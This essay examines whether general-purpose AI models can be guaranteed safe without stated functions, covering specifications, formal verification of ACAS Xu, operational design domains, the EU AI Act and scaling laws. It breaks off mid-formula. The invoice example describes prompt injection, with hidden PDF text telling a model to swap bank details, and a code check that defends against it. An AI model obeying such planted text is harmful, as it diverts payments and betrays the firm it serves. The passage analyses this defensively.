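# Can an advanced AI system trained on general internet data be guaranteed safe when its functions are not known in advance?

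## The argument and what "guaranteed safe" can mean

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot or coding assistant, is an AI model trained on broad data, mostly text from the web, that people can use for many tasks its makers never listed. A narrow system, such as the controller that locks and unlocks a train's doors, does one stated task under stated conditions. Engineers can give a safety guarantee for a system like the door controller. A safety guarantee is a backed claim that a stated system, used in a stated way, will not cause stated harms, or will cause them no more often than a stated rate. Some engineers and critics argue that nobody can give such a guarantee for a general-purpose model. How far they are right depends on how such a model is made and how strict a guarantee must be.

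### From web text to a working system

A programmer who writes software for train doors starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. It might require the doors to stay locked whenever the train's speed is above zero. The programmer writes code to meet that requirement, and a tester checks the code against it. If the doors ever open while the train is moving, an investigator can identify the requirement and the code that violated it.

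The developers of a general-purpose model write no such lines for what the model can do. They begin with a neural network, a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and with a vast body of text that software has cut into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. A training program then adjusts the parameters, over and over, so that the network gets better at predicting each token from the tokens before it. If x_t is the t-th token and θ stands for all the parameters, the program drives down the quantity

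L(θ) = −Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

Here p_θ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is large when that probability is low. This formula is the entire written objective at this stage, and it contains nothing about chemistry, French or tax law. But a network cannot predict the next line of a chemistry textbook very well without learning some chemistry, and the web contains many chemistry textbooks, along with text on nearly everything else.

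Developers typically train the model further by showing it sample answers to imitate. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a second model (a reward model) to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can supply the reward, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. This training makes some behaviour more frequent and some less, and it can add new skills, but it doesn't produce a list of the model's functions. People judged only samples, and nobody wrote down how the model extends those judgements to a request that no sample resembled.

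In the last step, developers connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a computer's command line. A simple program feeds the result of each action back to the model as new text, and the resulting system is called an agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition of a scientific review that the countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit agreed to support, describes agents as systems that plan and act toward goals with little or no human oversight. Tools are a large change for safety because they let a model carry out actions it could previously only describe, such as deleting a company's database.

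### The argument in four steps

1. An engineering guarantee covers a stated purpose, stated conditions and stated harms.
2. A model trained on broad web data has abilities that nobody specified and that its makers find only after training.
3. Companies then sell the model to automate work of many kinds, so nobody has stated its uses either.
4. So nobody can give such a guarantee for the model.

The opening premise is a fair description of practice. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists methods from other safety-critical industries, including "safety of the intended function", which requires engineers to provide evidence that a system is safe when it operates as intended. Engineers can't provide that evidence for a system with no intended function. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI?*, an essay on a forum for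 AI alignment researchers by someone who used to work at an engineering firm, makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with human-level ability across domains. One of the essay's conditions for high-reliability work is "You understand exactly what the thing is supposed to be doing." The author imagines telling an AGI to found a company and grow it, as Jeff Bezos did, and asks whether anyone could meet the condition. The essay's answer is "No way", but only "in one sense", which leaves room for other lessons from engineering.

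Good evidence supports the claim that developers discover a model's abilities after building it. In a note to the 2025 report, Bengio described test results that OpenAI had just released for its model o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, Bengio among them, had until recently thought out of reach. There was then no public information on what the model could do in real work. Testing has grown into an industry because abilities are not known in advance. Grill (2024), in *Constructing Capabilities*, describes an "avalanche of tests" that outsiders and companies run to find out what such products can do, whereas earlier practice tested a model for one specialised task.

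An ability that nobody specified may still have been foreseeable. In written testimony to a US Senate committee, the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell (2024) wrote that "the ability to speak human languages does not magically emerge". If abilities come from the data, a developer who knew the data well could anticipate more of them. But developers mostly don't know it well, and the bigger the dataset, the less likely they are to document or understand it.

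The premise about uses is the weakest of the three, because a buyer can specify a use even when the developer has not. The premise does fit the companies' general aims. OpenAI's charter, as Globaia quotes it, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and no engineer can draw up test conditions from that description. But a hospital that buys a model to transcribe doctors' notes has stated a use, and can state the conditions and harms that go with it. It still cannot remove the model's unlisted abilities.

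Even with all three premises granted, the conclusion reaches only guarantees of the kind that needs a stated purpose. Some claims about safety don't need one. A computer with no network connection cannot send an email, whichever model runs on it and whatever that model has learned. (It could still print something that persuades its operator to send the email, so the guarantee is real and also rather small.)

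### Who makes the argument

The argument's best-known statement is *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in First Monday by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the DAIR Institute, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they write that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard engineering principles, while "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Jaiswal (2025), in a research summary with the same title, quotes their reason: for a system that is supposed to perform any task, "one cannot design appropriate tests" of what people should and should not use it for. Jaiswal also attributes to them the remark above about developers and their large datasets. Gebru and Torres recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

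Most of the paper is about its larger thesis, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page presents as the claim that much of the motive for building AGI has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. A reader can accept either this claim or the point about testing and reject the other.

The testing claim is about missing requirements, so it would apply even to an AGI whose goals were entirely good. It is also a claim about AGI, a system that its critics call imaginary, though Gebru and Torres extend it to present products, which they call "unscoped and thus unsafe". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that AGI has no agreed definition and that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating it as more uniform than it is. The definitions that Globaia collects support this point. One describes a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment, and another describes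 a computer that matches the cognitive abilities of a well-educated human in real time. This disagreement supports the charge that AGI is undefined, but it weakens the charge that nothing could count as a test, because an examiner would have some idea how to begin testing for the abilities of a well-educated human, though not for performance in "any environment". The argument is stronger when it is applied to the general-purpose models that companies already sell.

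The "thus" in "unscoped and thus unsafe" also needs care. A missing scope means only that nobody has shown the system to be safe. A bridge that no engineer has inspected may still stand for a century. Safety engineers often keep a system out of service until it has been shown to be safe, and for a nuclear plant they are surely right, but this is a rule about the burden of proof, not evidence that harm will occur.

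Others hold related views. Heidy Khlaaf (2023), a safety engineer, objects that machine-learning researchers borrow terms such as "safety" from her field and misuse them. Roel Dobbe, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argues for specialised systems. The position paper *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls on the field to prioritise specific engineering goals. On a podcast recorded with Hanna in December 2025, Emily Bender credited Gebru, Mitchell and others with the criticism that AGI is "unscoped technology, and therefore an invalid engineering goal".

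### Safe, reliable, aligned

Khlaaf's complaint about borrowed words matters in practice because a developer's evidence is often about something other than safety. Safety concerns harm, reliability concerns whether a system does its job consistently, and alignment concerns whether a model works toward the goals its developers and users intend.

A system can have either safety or reliability without the other. Railway engineers design signals to turn red when a circuit fails. A signal with a bad circuit is unreliable, because it stops trains unnecessarily, but still safe. A model that correctly answers every question about how to make a nerve agent is reliable but dangerous.

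Alignment is also distinct from safety, and a system can have either one without the other. Suppose a model in a clinic works toward exactly the outcome the doctor wants, but reads a child's weight of 40 pounds as 40 kilograms. It recommends more than twice the right dose, which is unsafe even though its aims are right. A chess program is misaligned if its training has left it prolonging games when its makers wanted it to win them, but it harms nobody.

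A high score on a benchmark of medical questions is evidence of reliability on those questions, and a low rate of deceptive answers is evidence of alignment under the test conditions. Both can support an argument for safety, but someone still has to make that argument and name the harms.

### Four grades of guarantee

People who say that a system is "guaranteed safe" can mean claims of very different strength.

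**Proof for all inputs.** The strongest claim is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every input covered. In symbols, the output f(x) satisfies a condition S for every x in a set X. For the train doors, x is a speed and the state of some buttons, and S is a short formula. For a general-purpose model, nobody has written a formula S that separates harmful text from harmless text. It is hard to see how anyone could write one about the text alone, since the same paragraph on lethal doses protects a nurse's patients and helps a poisoner. The number of inputs doesn't by itself rule out a proof, even though a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A proof that a sorting program works covers infinitely many lists. The four-step argument is about as strong as arguments in this area get against the claim that someone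 has proved a general-purpose model safe without qualification. It doesn't apply to proofs of small properties, such as a cap on the length of the output.

**A guarantee can be a proof or bound relative to assumptions.** *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to build guarantees from a formal safety specification, a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings) and a verifier that checks the system against both. Roughly, the guarantee is that if the world behaves as the world model describes, the probability that the system violates the specification is at most ε. The paper agrees with Gebru and Torres that tests alone cannot support a guarantee, but draws the opposite conclusion, that researchers should look for something better than tests. Unforeseen abilities are less of a problem here, because a verifier can in principle check a proposed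 action without a list of what the model can do. Unstated uses remain a problem, because someone has to write the specification and the world model for each setting, and for a model that does most economically valuable work, that is a great deal to describe. The paper presents the strategy as a research programme, calling it "promising and underexplored".

A **statistical bound on the failure rate** is a claim that, with a stated confidence, the system causes harm in no more than a fraction p of uses. That fraction depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and situations the system meets in real use, with their frequencies. Suppose a help-desk model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 questions about bills and 1 in 50 questions about medicines. If 1% of the questions are about medicines, its overall rate is about 3 in 10,000. If half of them are, the rate is about 1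 in 100, more than thirty times higher, although the model hasn't changed. A seller who doesn't know what customers will ask therefore can't quote a single rate, but a buyer who knows the mix of questions and can keep it steady may be able to. The argument thus rules out a failure rate for the model in general, but not for a particular deployment. It is a separate difficulty, which also affects narrow systems, that testing can only establish rates down to a certain size. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the assurance of conventional computer systems and warn that testing alone is insufficient.

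"Guaranteed safe" can mean **a reasoned judgement that the risk is acceptable**. This judgement is usually made through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The four-step argument is weakest against this meaning, because a safety case can allow for unknown abilities and rely on other facts, such as what the system has access to or how quickly an operator can shut it off. But a careful judgement is less than the word "guarantee" implies, and a hospital director who asks for a guarantee should be told so. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* notes that safety cases are easier to make for models with limited capabilities, because such models often pose less risk. They are harder to make for advanced models, which are the ones people most want them for.

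### "Not yet clear" and "cannot"

The same *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024, says that it is "not yet clear" how to give a quantitative guarantee of safety, that methods for quantifying risk are at a very early stage, and that best practices from other safety-critical industries are difficult to apply to AI. It adds that risk estimates too uncertain to rely on can still inform a high-stakes decision and make its assumptions explicit.

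In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe takes the "unsatisfying conclusion" of the full January 2025 edition to be that the best available technical safeguards still have highly significant limitations. He finds this unsurprising because, in his view, a model cannot be safe in isolation from the system around it. He suggests that for many safety-critical settings the logical course may be to build something simpler.

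It is not yet clear how to guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, but that doesn't show it cannot be done. The models are so recent that nobody would probably have produced a guarantee yet, even if one is possible but hard. Showing that a guarantee is impossible requires a reason based on the nature of the models. The missing specification is such a reason, but only for guarantees that depend on knowing everything the model is for.

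## Stating what the system is for and where it will be used

A neural network can have a specification, and researchers have proved that some networks meet theirs. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and people worried that it would not fit on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks that approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that a prototype of these networks gives the right advice.

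### What the ACAS Xu proof covers

Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to the intruder measured from the aircraft's own heading, the intruder's relative heading ψ, the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The last two select one of the 45 networks, and the other five are its inputs. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 nodes in total and outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict" (carry on), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

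Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One of them, in plain words, is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. If s_a(x) is the score for advice a on input x, and COC stands for "clear of conflict", the property is

s_COC(x) > min_a s_a(x) for every x with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

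with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second.

To prove the property, they searched for an input that violates it. Each hidden node computes z, a weighted sum of values from the layer before, and outputs max(0, z), so it either passes z on or outputs zero. Fixing which nodes do which reduces the network to linear equations that a standard algorithm can solve, but 300 nodes have 2^300 combinations. Reluplex, the team's program, starts from values that may break the max rule at some nodes and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into cases only where the repairs keep failing, which kept the search manageable for networks of this size. If the search ends without finding a violating input, the property holds at every point in the range. Simulation can't show this. Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a fault could still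 have lain between two of them.

The property held for all 42 networks it applied to, and checking this took about eight hours of computing. A property about distant, slow intruders held for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other 4. Another property failed on 35 networks, but people reviewed the behaviour and judged it acceptable. In one case the search found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain the network to correct this.

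The proof covers only how the numbers that go into the network relate to the numbers that come out. It doesn't cover whether the sensors measured ρ correctly, whether a pilot follows the advice, or whether the two aircraft then miss each other. At the speeds in the property above, two aircraft at the same height and 1,800 feet apart meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn changes an aircraft's heading by only 3 degrees per second, so the right advice would come far too late to prevent a collision.

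*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems (2020)* noted that nobody had proved that collisions were impossible. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove it. They started from every state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation. They worked out which states could have led there one second earlier given the networks' advice, and repeated the step until they either reached the start of an encounter or ran out of earlier states. They found collisions even though they made the system's task easier by assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies in a straight line. When they put stricter limits on the speed of the aircraft using the system, they could prove that no collisions occur with a version that rounds its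 inputs to a grid.

Rounding in computer arithmetic leaves another gap. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation, and Katz and colleagues say their precautions against rounding error do not guarantee a sound proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this is a practical problem by finding inputs that violated properties a verification program had reported as proved.

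So the networks were guaranteed to satisfy some written properties, but the prototype as a whole was not guaranteed to avoid collisions. Because the system's purpose and conditions are written down, people can identify each gap and work on it. They can also measure the system against an official standard. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a proposal for certifying neural networks, cites the minimum performance standards that the aviation body RTCA issued for ACAS Xu in December 2020.

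### From a function to a safety requirement

Safety engineers usually start by stating the system's function. They then state its operational design domain, a written description of the conditions under which the system should work properly. The term comes from automated driving. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, so its makers have to specify which roads and weather it is designed for. Only then can the engineers list hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm, and rate each by how severe and how likely the harm would be. For hazards too serious to accept, they write safety requirements, often with a target failure rate.

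*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses a lane change to show how a safety requirement differs from a functional one. The functional requirement is that the car gets into the appropriate lane for its turn. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that makes its turn by cutting in front of a lorry meets only the functional requirement, while a car that misses its turn because it never leaves its lane meets only the safety requirement. The safety requirement can't be derived from the functional one. It comes from a hazard (collision with a neighbouring vehicle), and it makes sense only on roads with lanes and speed limits.

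Khlaaf uses this to object to how AI developers talk about alignment. In her terms, alignment is a functional requirement. Safety work begins with the harm a system can do while meeting that requirement.

Engineers often draw the whole process as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements for the complete system to those for subsystems and then single parts. The right side runs up through tests of the parts, the subsystems and the complete system, each against the requirement at the same height. Shaw (2026) points out in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that different suppliers may build different parts, and that they depend on precise specifications from one another.

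Even for a narrow system, a statement of what it should do can be misread. Shaw retells a case that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson described forty years ago, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. The requirement was that if a fault occurred, the program should leave all controlled variables as they were. The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought of settings such as the position of a valve. When a fault occurred just after the program had opened the catalyst valve, the program kept its settings as they were and the reactor overheated. But because the requirement had been written down, an investigator could find the sentence that the two groups had read differently. Shaw worries that people who go straight from a request in ordinary language to a working result skip the step at which someone could catch such a misreading.

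She also reports an argument by Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, that machine learning breaks the V because it is probabilistic and the V needs rigour. This seems too broad. The ACAS Xu networks were also trained, and nobody wrote a requirement for any single node, so the bottom of their V is missing. But they did have requirements at the top of the V. Researchers could check each network as a whole against stated properties and against the lookup table, and when a network and the table disagreed, they knew which one to correct. A general-purpose model lacks those top-level requirements as well.

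### When nobody has written the conditions

Khlaaf argues that evaluating the risk of general-purpose models has become intractable without a defined operating envelope, because they have too many applications and each has its own risks. The difficulty she describes is the amount of work, which her own method illustrates. She proposes an operational design domain for AI with five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could come (such as training data or the user interface), the protected characteristics of people who might suffer, and the assets at stake. Assessors are supposed to go through the entries and consider how they interact. Her sample lists contain 17 application areas, 8 roles for people and 19 protected characteristics, which alone make 2,584 combinations. If the application is fixed, 152 remain, which a team could get through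 in a few weeks.

She therefore proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no certificate exists for vehicles in general. She argues that insisting on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task would go against established safety practice.

Stating what the system is for and where it will be used gives an assessor somewhere to start, but each hazard still needs a likelihood. Khlaaf leaves the method for estimating it to others. Her reason is that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. An assessor could therefore list every hazard for one use, along with its severity, and still have no probabilities.

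Roel Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* starts from what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can do, but software has no such physical limit, so companies keep adding functions to it. When something goes wrong, they tend to add another layer of software instead of rethinking the design. Eventually, software is limited by how much people can understand. Leveson wrote that the worst trouble comes when "nobody understands what the software should do", or what it should avoid doing. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case because its developers neither defined its functions nor understand its internal workings. He adds that many companies build products on another company's model, which further separates the people who know the software from those who know the hospital or factory where it is used.

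This is why he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. But when he asks whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe, he gives a milder answer, "In some ways, yes", which fits his premises better. He illustrates how safety depends on the whole system with weather forecasts in aviation, which are often wrong but which pilots can use safely because they get fresh measurements and have training for surprises. If an unreliable forecast can be part of a safe system, a general-purpose model might be too. His premises do imply that nobody can call the model safe by itself, but the same is true of a narrow model or a brake pedal.

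What generality changes is how much of the surrounding system anyone can describe.

### One model, two descriptions

Suppose a firm buys a general-purpose model to process invoices, and the developer also sells the same model as an agent that can do any task on a computer. The operational design domain for each use might look like this.

| Entry | Invoice processor | Agent for any computer task |
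|---|---|---|
| Task | Copy six fields (supplier, invoice number, date, currency, total, bank account) into a draft ledger entry | Whatever the user asks |
| Inputs | PDF invoices in English or German from 400 registered suppliers | Any file, message, website or screen |
| Users | Two accounts clerks | Anyone with a subscription |
| Permitted actions | Write a draft entry; no email, web access or payments | Any click or command that the user's account allows |
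| Correct result | The six fields match the invoice | Depends on the request |
| People at risk | The firm and its suppliers | Nobody can list them |
| When to stop | Unknown supplier, unreadable page or total above €10,000: pass to a clerk | No stated boundary to detect |
| Model version | One fixed version; new tests after any change | The same entry is possible |

The invoice processor's hazards follow from its column in the table. The firm could pay the wrong account, pay twice, or pay the wrong amount. A fraudster could also use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as hidden text in a PDF telling it to replace the bank details. The firm can set a strong safety requirement for the bank account: no payment leaves unless the account number in the draft matches the one in the supplier register. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce this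 whatever the model outputs, so if the code and the register are right, the firm doesn't need to understand how the model works to trust this check. A wrong amount sent to the right supplier is harder to guard against, and there the firm depends on measured error rates and on the clerks.

In the agent's column, an operator can still fill in the entries about the surroundings, for example by fixing the model version, giving the agent a fresh machine with no saved passwords, or blocking its network access. The entries about the task stay blank, and most hazards depend on both the task and the surroundings. Deleting 4,000 files is the right result if the user wanted to clear duplicates from a disk, but a disaster if the files were the only copies of signed contracts. A rule against deleting any files would make the agent useless for clearing duplicates, and a rule against deleting "important"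 files isn't a specification until somebody says which files are important. Somebody can do that for a stated job, but for "any computer task" the question comes up again with every request, and only the user is there to answer it, who may have bought the agent to avoid making such decisions.

The developer could describe the uses one at a time, as Khlaaf recommends. Over time, more systems would have safety arguments, but the developer would still be selling the product for uses that no safety argument covers.

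### Does narrow packaging make a model narrow?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that any system built on a general-purpose model is itself general-purpose, however narrowly it is packaged. Writing about the police, they apply this even to a model that only extracts fields from text, so they would not accept the left-hand column as a description of a narrow system. Their argument is conceptual and has not yet been peer reviewed, and they did not trial a police tool. But it carefully describes what a buyer loses when a general model replaces a narrow one, under four headings that most official guidance uses.

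Developers can calculate an error rate for a narrow tool such as a face matcher because building it requires them to define the task and collect examples with known answers. The accuracy of a witness statement summary is harder to measure because there is no single right answer, and a summary can leave out the one detail that matters even if every sentence in it is true. Relins and Birks cite Rein (2025), who gave models programming tasks with automatic tests and found that code that passed the tests was often still unfit for use.

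Bias poses a similar difficulty. An auditor can check a narrow risk score by comparing its error rates for different ethnic groups. But a model that drafts reports may describe one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and an auditor would have to read many reports closely to find such a pattern. The result would also apply only to the version of the model that was tested.

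Developers can explain a narrow tool's score by varying the inputs and seeing which ones change it. A general-purpose model will produce a fluent justification for anything, but Relins and Birks cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which the stated reasoning often left out the factors that had determined the answer. Reading the justification may therefore make an officer more confident without making them better informed.

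Accountability suffers when a system produces a finished analysis instead of a risk score. An officer can combine a risk score with what she knows about the case and decide. She can find errors in a finished analysis only by working out the right analysis herself, in which case the tool saves her no work. Relins and Birks call human oversight "incoherent" for such tasks.

That last claim is too strong as a general rule, because checking is often quicker than writing. An officer can compare ten quotations in a summary with the recording much faster than she could have written the summary. But she can't find omissions that way, and in police work they may matter most.

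Their argument about accuracy also doesn't apply to the invoice processor, because it depends on there being no agreed standard for a correct output, and the six fields have one. A clerk can check the invoice to see whether the total is €1,240.00. So the rule that a general-purpose model makes every system around it general-purpose is too strong when the output is short and checkable, though it is about right for prose. The rule is more defensible as a rule about evidence. Packaging the model doesn't change anything inside it, so the firm can't rely on test results from some other use, and it has to test again whenever the developer replaces the model.

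Relins and Birks also observe that developers could not build a narrow tool without defining its task and measuring its errors, so they did some safety work whether or not they cared about safety. That work was often not enough, as Relins and Birks acknowledge about narrow tools in criminal justice. With a general-purpose model, a police force can start with a prompt and skip both the definition and the measurements.

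### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also starts from a stated purpose. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system normally counts as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes ranking job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks from its intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

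A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme, and the Act deals with it separately. It distinguishes the model from the systems that companies build on it. The model's developer must document it and give information to those companies. For a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the developer must also evaluate the model and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. These duties apply even if no use has been stated. The 10^25 figure is a proxy for what a model might be able to do, chosen partly because developers can count operations but not abilities.

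Whoever gives the system a purpose is then responsible for that purpose. The invoice processor is probably not high-risk, since bookkeeping is not on the list. But if an employer takes a general assistant that was not high-risk and uses it to rank job applicants, the employer has changed its purpose, and the Act gives the employer the duties of a provider. This is close to Khlaaf's rule of one assessment per use and has the same weakness, but more severely. The employer knows how it will use the system, but it didn't train the model, can't inspect it, and has to analyse the hazards with whatever documents the developer provides.

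In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe objects that the Act relies on product-safety standards, which deal mostly with technical measures. He expects large companies to benefit from standards that let them certify a general-purpose system once for many settings, and he thinks organisations will need further measures of their own. For high-risk systems, the Act requires the provider to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is the weakest sense in which people use "guaranteed safe", and the Act does not require a guarantee in the strict sense.

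### Computers are general too

An obvious reply is that engineers can take the model as given and make the safety argument for the application, as they do with computer chips. People don't call chips or operating systems "unscoped and thus unsafe", even though both are general-purpose and a chip's manufacturer doesn't know whether the chip will run a pacemaker or a video game.

This is a good reply to the simplest version of the argument, that a system cannot be safe because it is general. It also supports Khlaaf's remedy, since an application is just a stated use. But it slightly overstates how safe ordinary computing is. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed some 8.5 million Windows machines, many of them in hospitals, banks and airlines. Shaw, who recounts the case, puts the estimated damage at more than 5 billion dollars. The company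 had tested its last release of code months before, and the faulty file was only data. The machines crashed even though many of the organisations using them had presumably taken some care to make their own applications safe.

The comparison fails mainly because a model has no equivalent of a chip's specification, which covers every instruction. The chip's manufacturer doesn't know why a program will add two numbers, but it specifies exactly what the add instruction does with any two numbers, so an application engineer can build on that. Even the rounding errors that undermine proofs about ACAS Xu are well defined. Jia and Rinard conclude that a verification program must model floating-point arithmetic accurately or allow for the worst case, which is possible because a published standard fixes how computers round. No such document exists for what a model does with the instruction "extract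 the total from this invoice". An application engineer who tests that instruction a thousand times learns only what the model did in those tests.

Instructions and data are also easier to keep apart in conventional software than in a language model. An accounting program stores the text on an invoice as data, and if an attacker gets a program to run data as instructions, engineers treat this as a fault and fix it. A language model receives the firm's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train it to prioritize the firm's instructions, but they have to measure how reliably it does so because no built-in rule enforces that priority.

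The other difference is that the application inherits abilities from the model that its purpose doesn't require. A computer with only an accounting program on it has the abilities that the programmers gave it, along with their mistakes. A model installed to handle invoices can also write a persuasive letter to a supplier or look for weaknesses in the firm's network, if something in its input prompts it to and its connections allow it. In the reply's defence, a hacked computer will also do things its owner never wanted, and the usual defences carry over: few permissions, no unnecessary connections, and simple code that checks every output before it is acted on. These work best when an engineer can say which connections are dangerous, which requires some idea of what the model could do with them.

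## Predicting what a model will be able to do

To decide which of a model's connections are dangerous, an engineer needs to forecast its abilities. The four-step argument assumes that nobody can, because the makers of a general-purpose model find out what it can do only after training. Some good anecdotes support this. Dario Amodei, who was a vice president of research at OpenAI before he co-founded its rival Anthropic, has said that while OpenAI was training GPT-3, the company found that the model could speak Italian and write Python, which nobody had anticipated. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript. In the news report that Matuschak quotes in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, Amodei adds that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of a model's abilities.

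But developers can predict one fact about a model quite well before they train it, which is its loss.

### What scaling laws predict

The loss is the penalty that training drives down, averaged over tokens. Researchers have found that it falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as they add parameters, data and computing power. The most widely used form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five numbers by training a series of smaller models and fitting the curve to their losses. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters. If α is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has half as much of it.

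Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N times D, so a developer with a fixed budget C has to divide it between a larger model and more data. At the best division, the loss above E is itself a power law:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With α and β both at 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and a hundred times the computing power halves the loss above E.

Fitting these curves takes care. The two most influential studies, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, disagreed about how best to divide computing power between model size and training data, and developers who followed the earlier study trained their models on too little data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute much of the trouble with small models to poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the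 parameters. They fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, small errors grew as they extended the curve, so they recommend small experiments more for learning how a design behaves as it grows than for predicting an exact loss.

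Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would be little help in predicting which tasks it will master, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million belongs to the answer to a three-digit sum, and a new model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.1. The model has learned to do these sums, but this lowers its overall loss by only about 0.000005. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this with the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

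### The dispute over sudden abilities

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, argued that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable abilities. Their clearest example was three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. They warned that harmful abilities might appear the same way.

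Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon its usual definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. The most instructive of the paper's more than twenty cases is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and even its developers, who knew the model best and had seen this result, misjudged what would improve it. They suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason, but Google's PaLM later scored above chance with much the same design and about five times as much computing power as the largest earlier models had used.

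The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. GPT-3 began to do arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. A safety engineer therefore can't look up a threshold for a dangerous ability and keep the next model below it.

Wei and colleagues noticed a possible flaw in their own evidence. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, it can hide gradual improvement. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this into a general explanation. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

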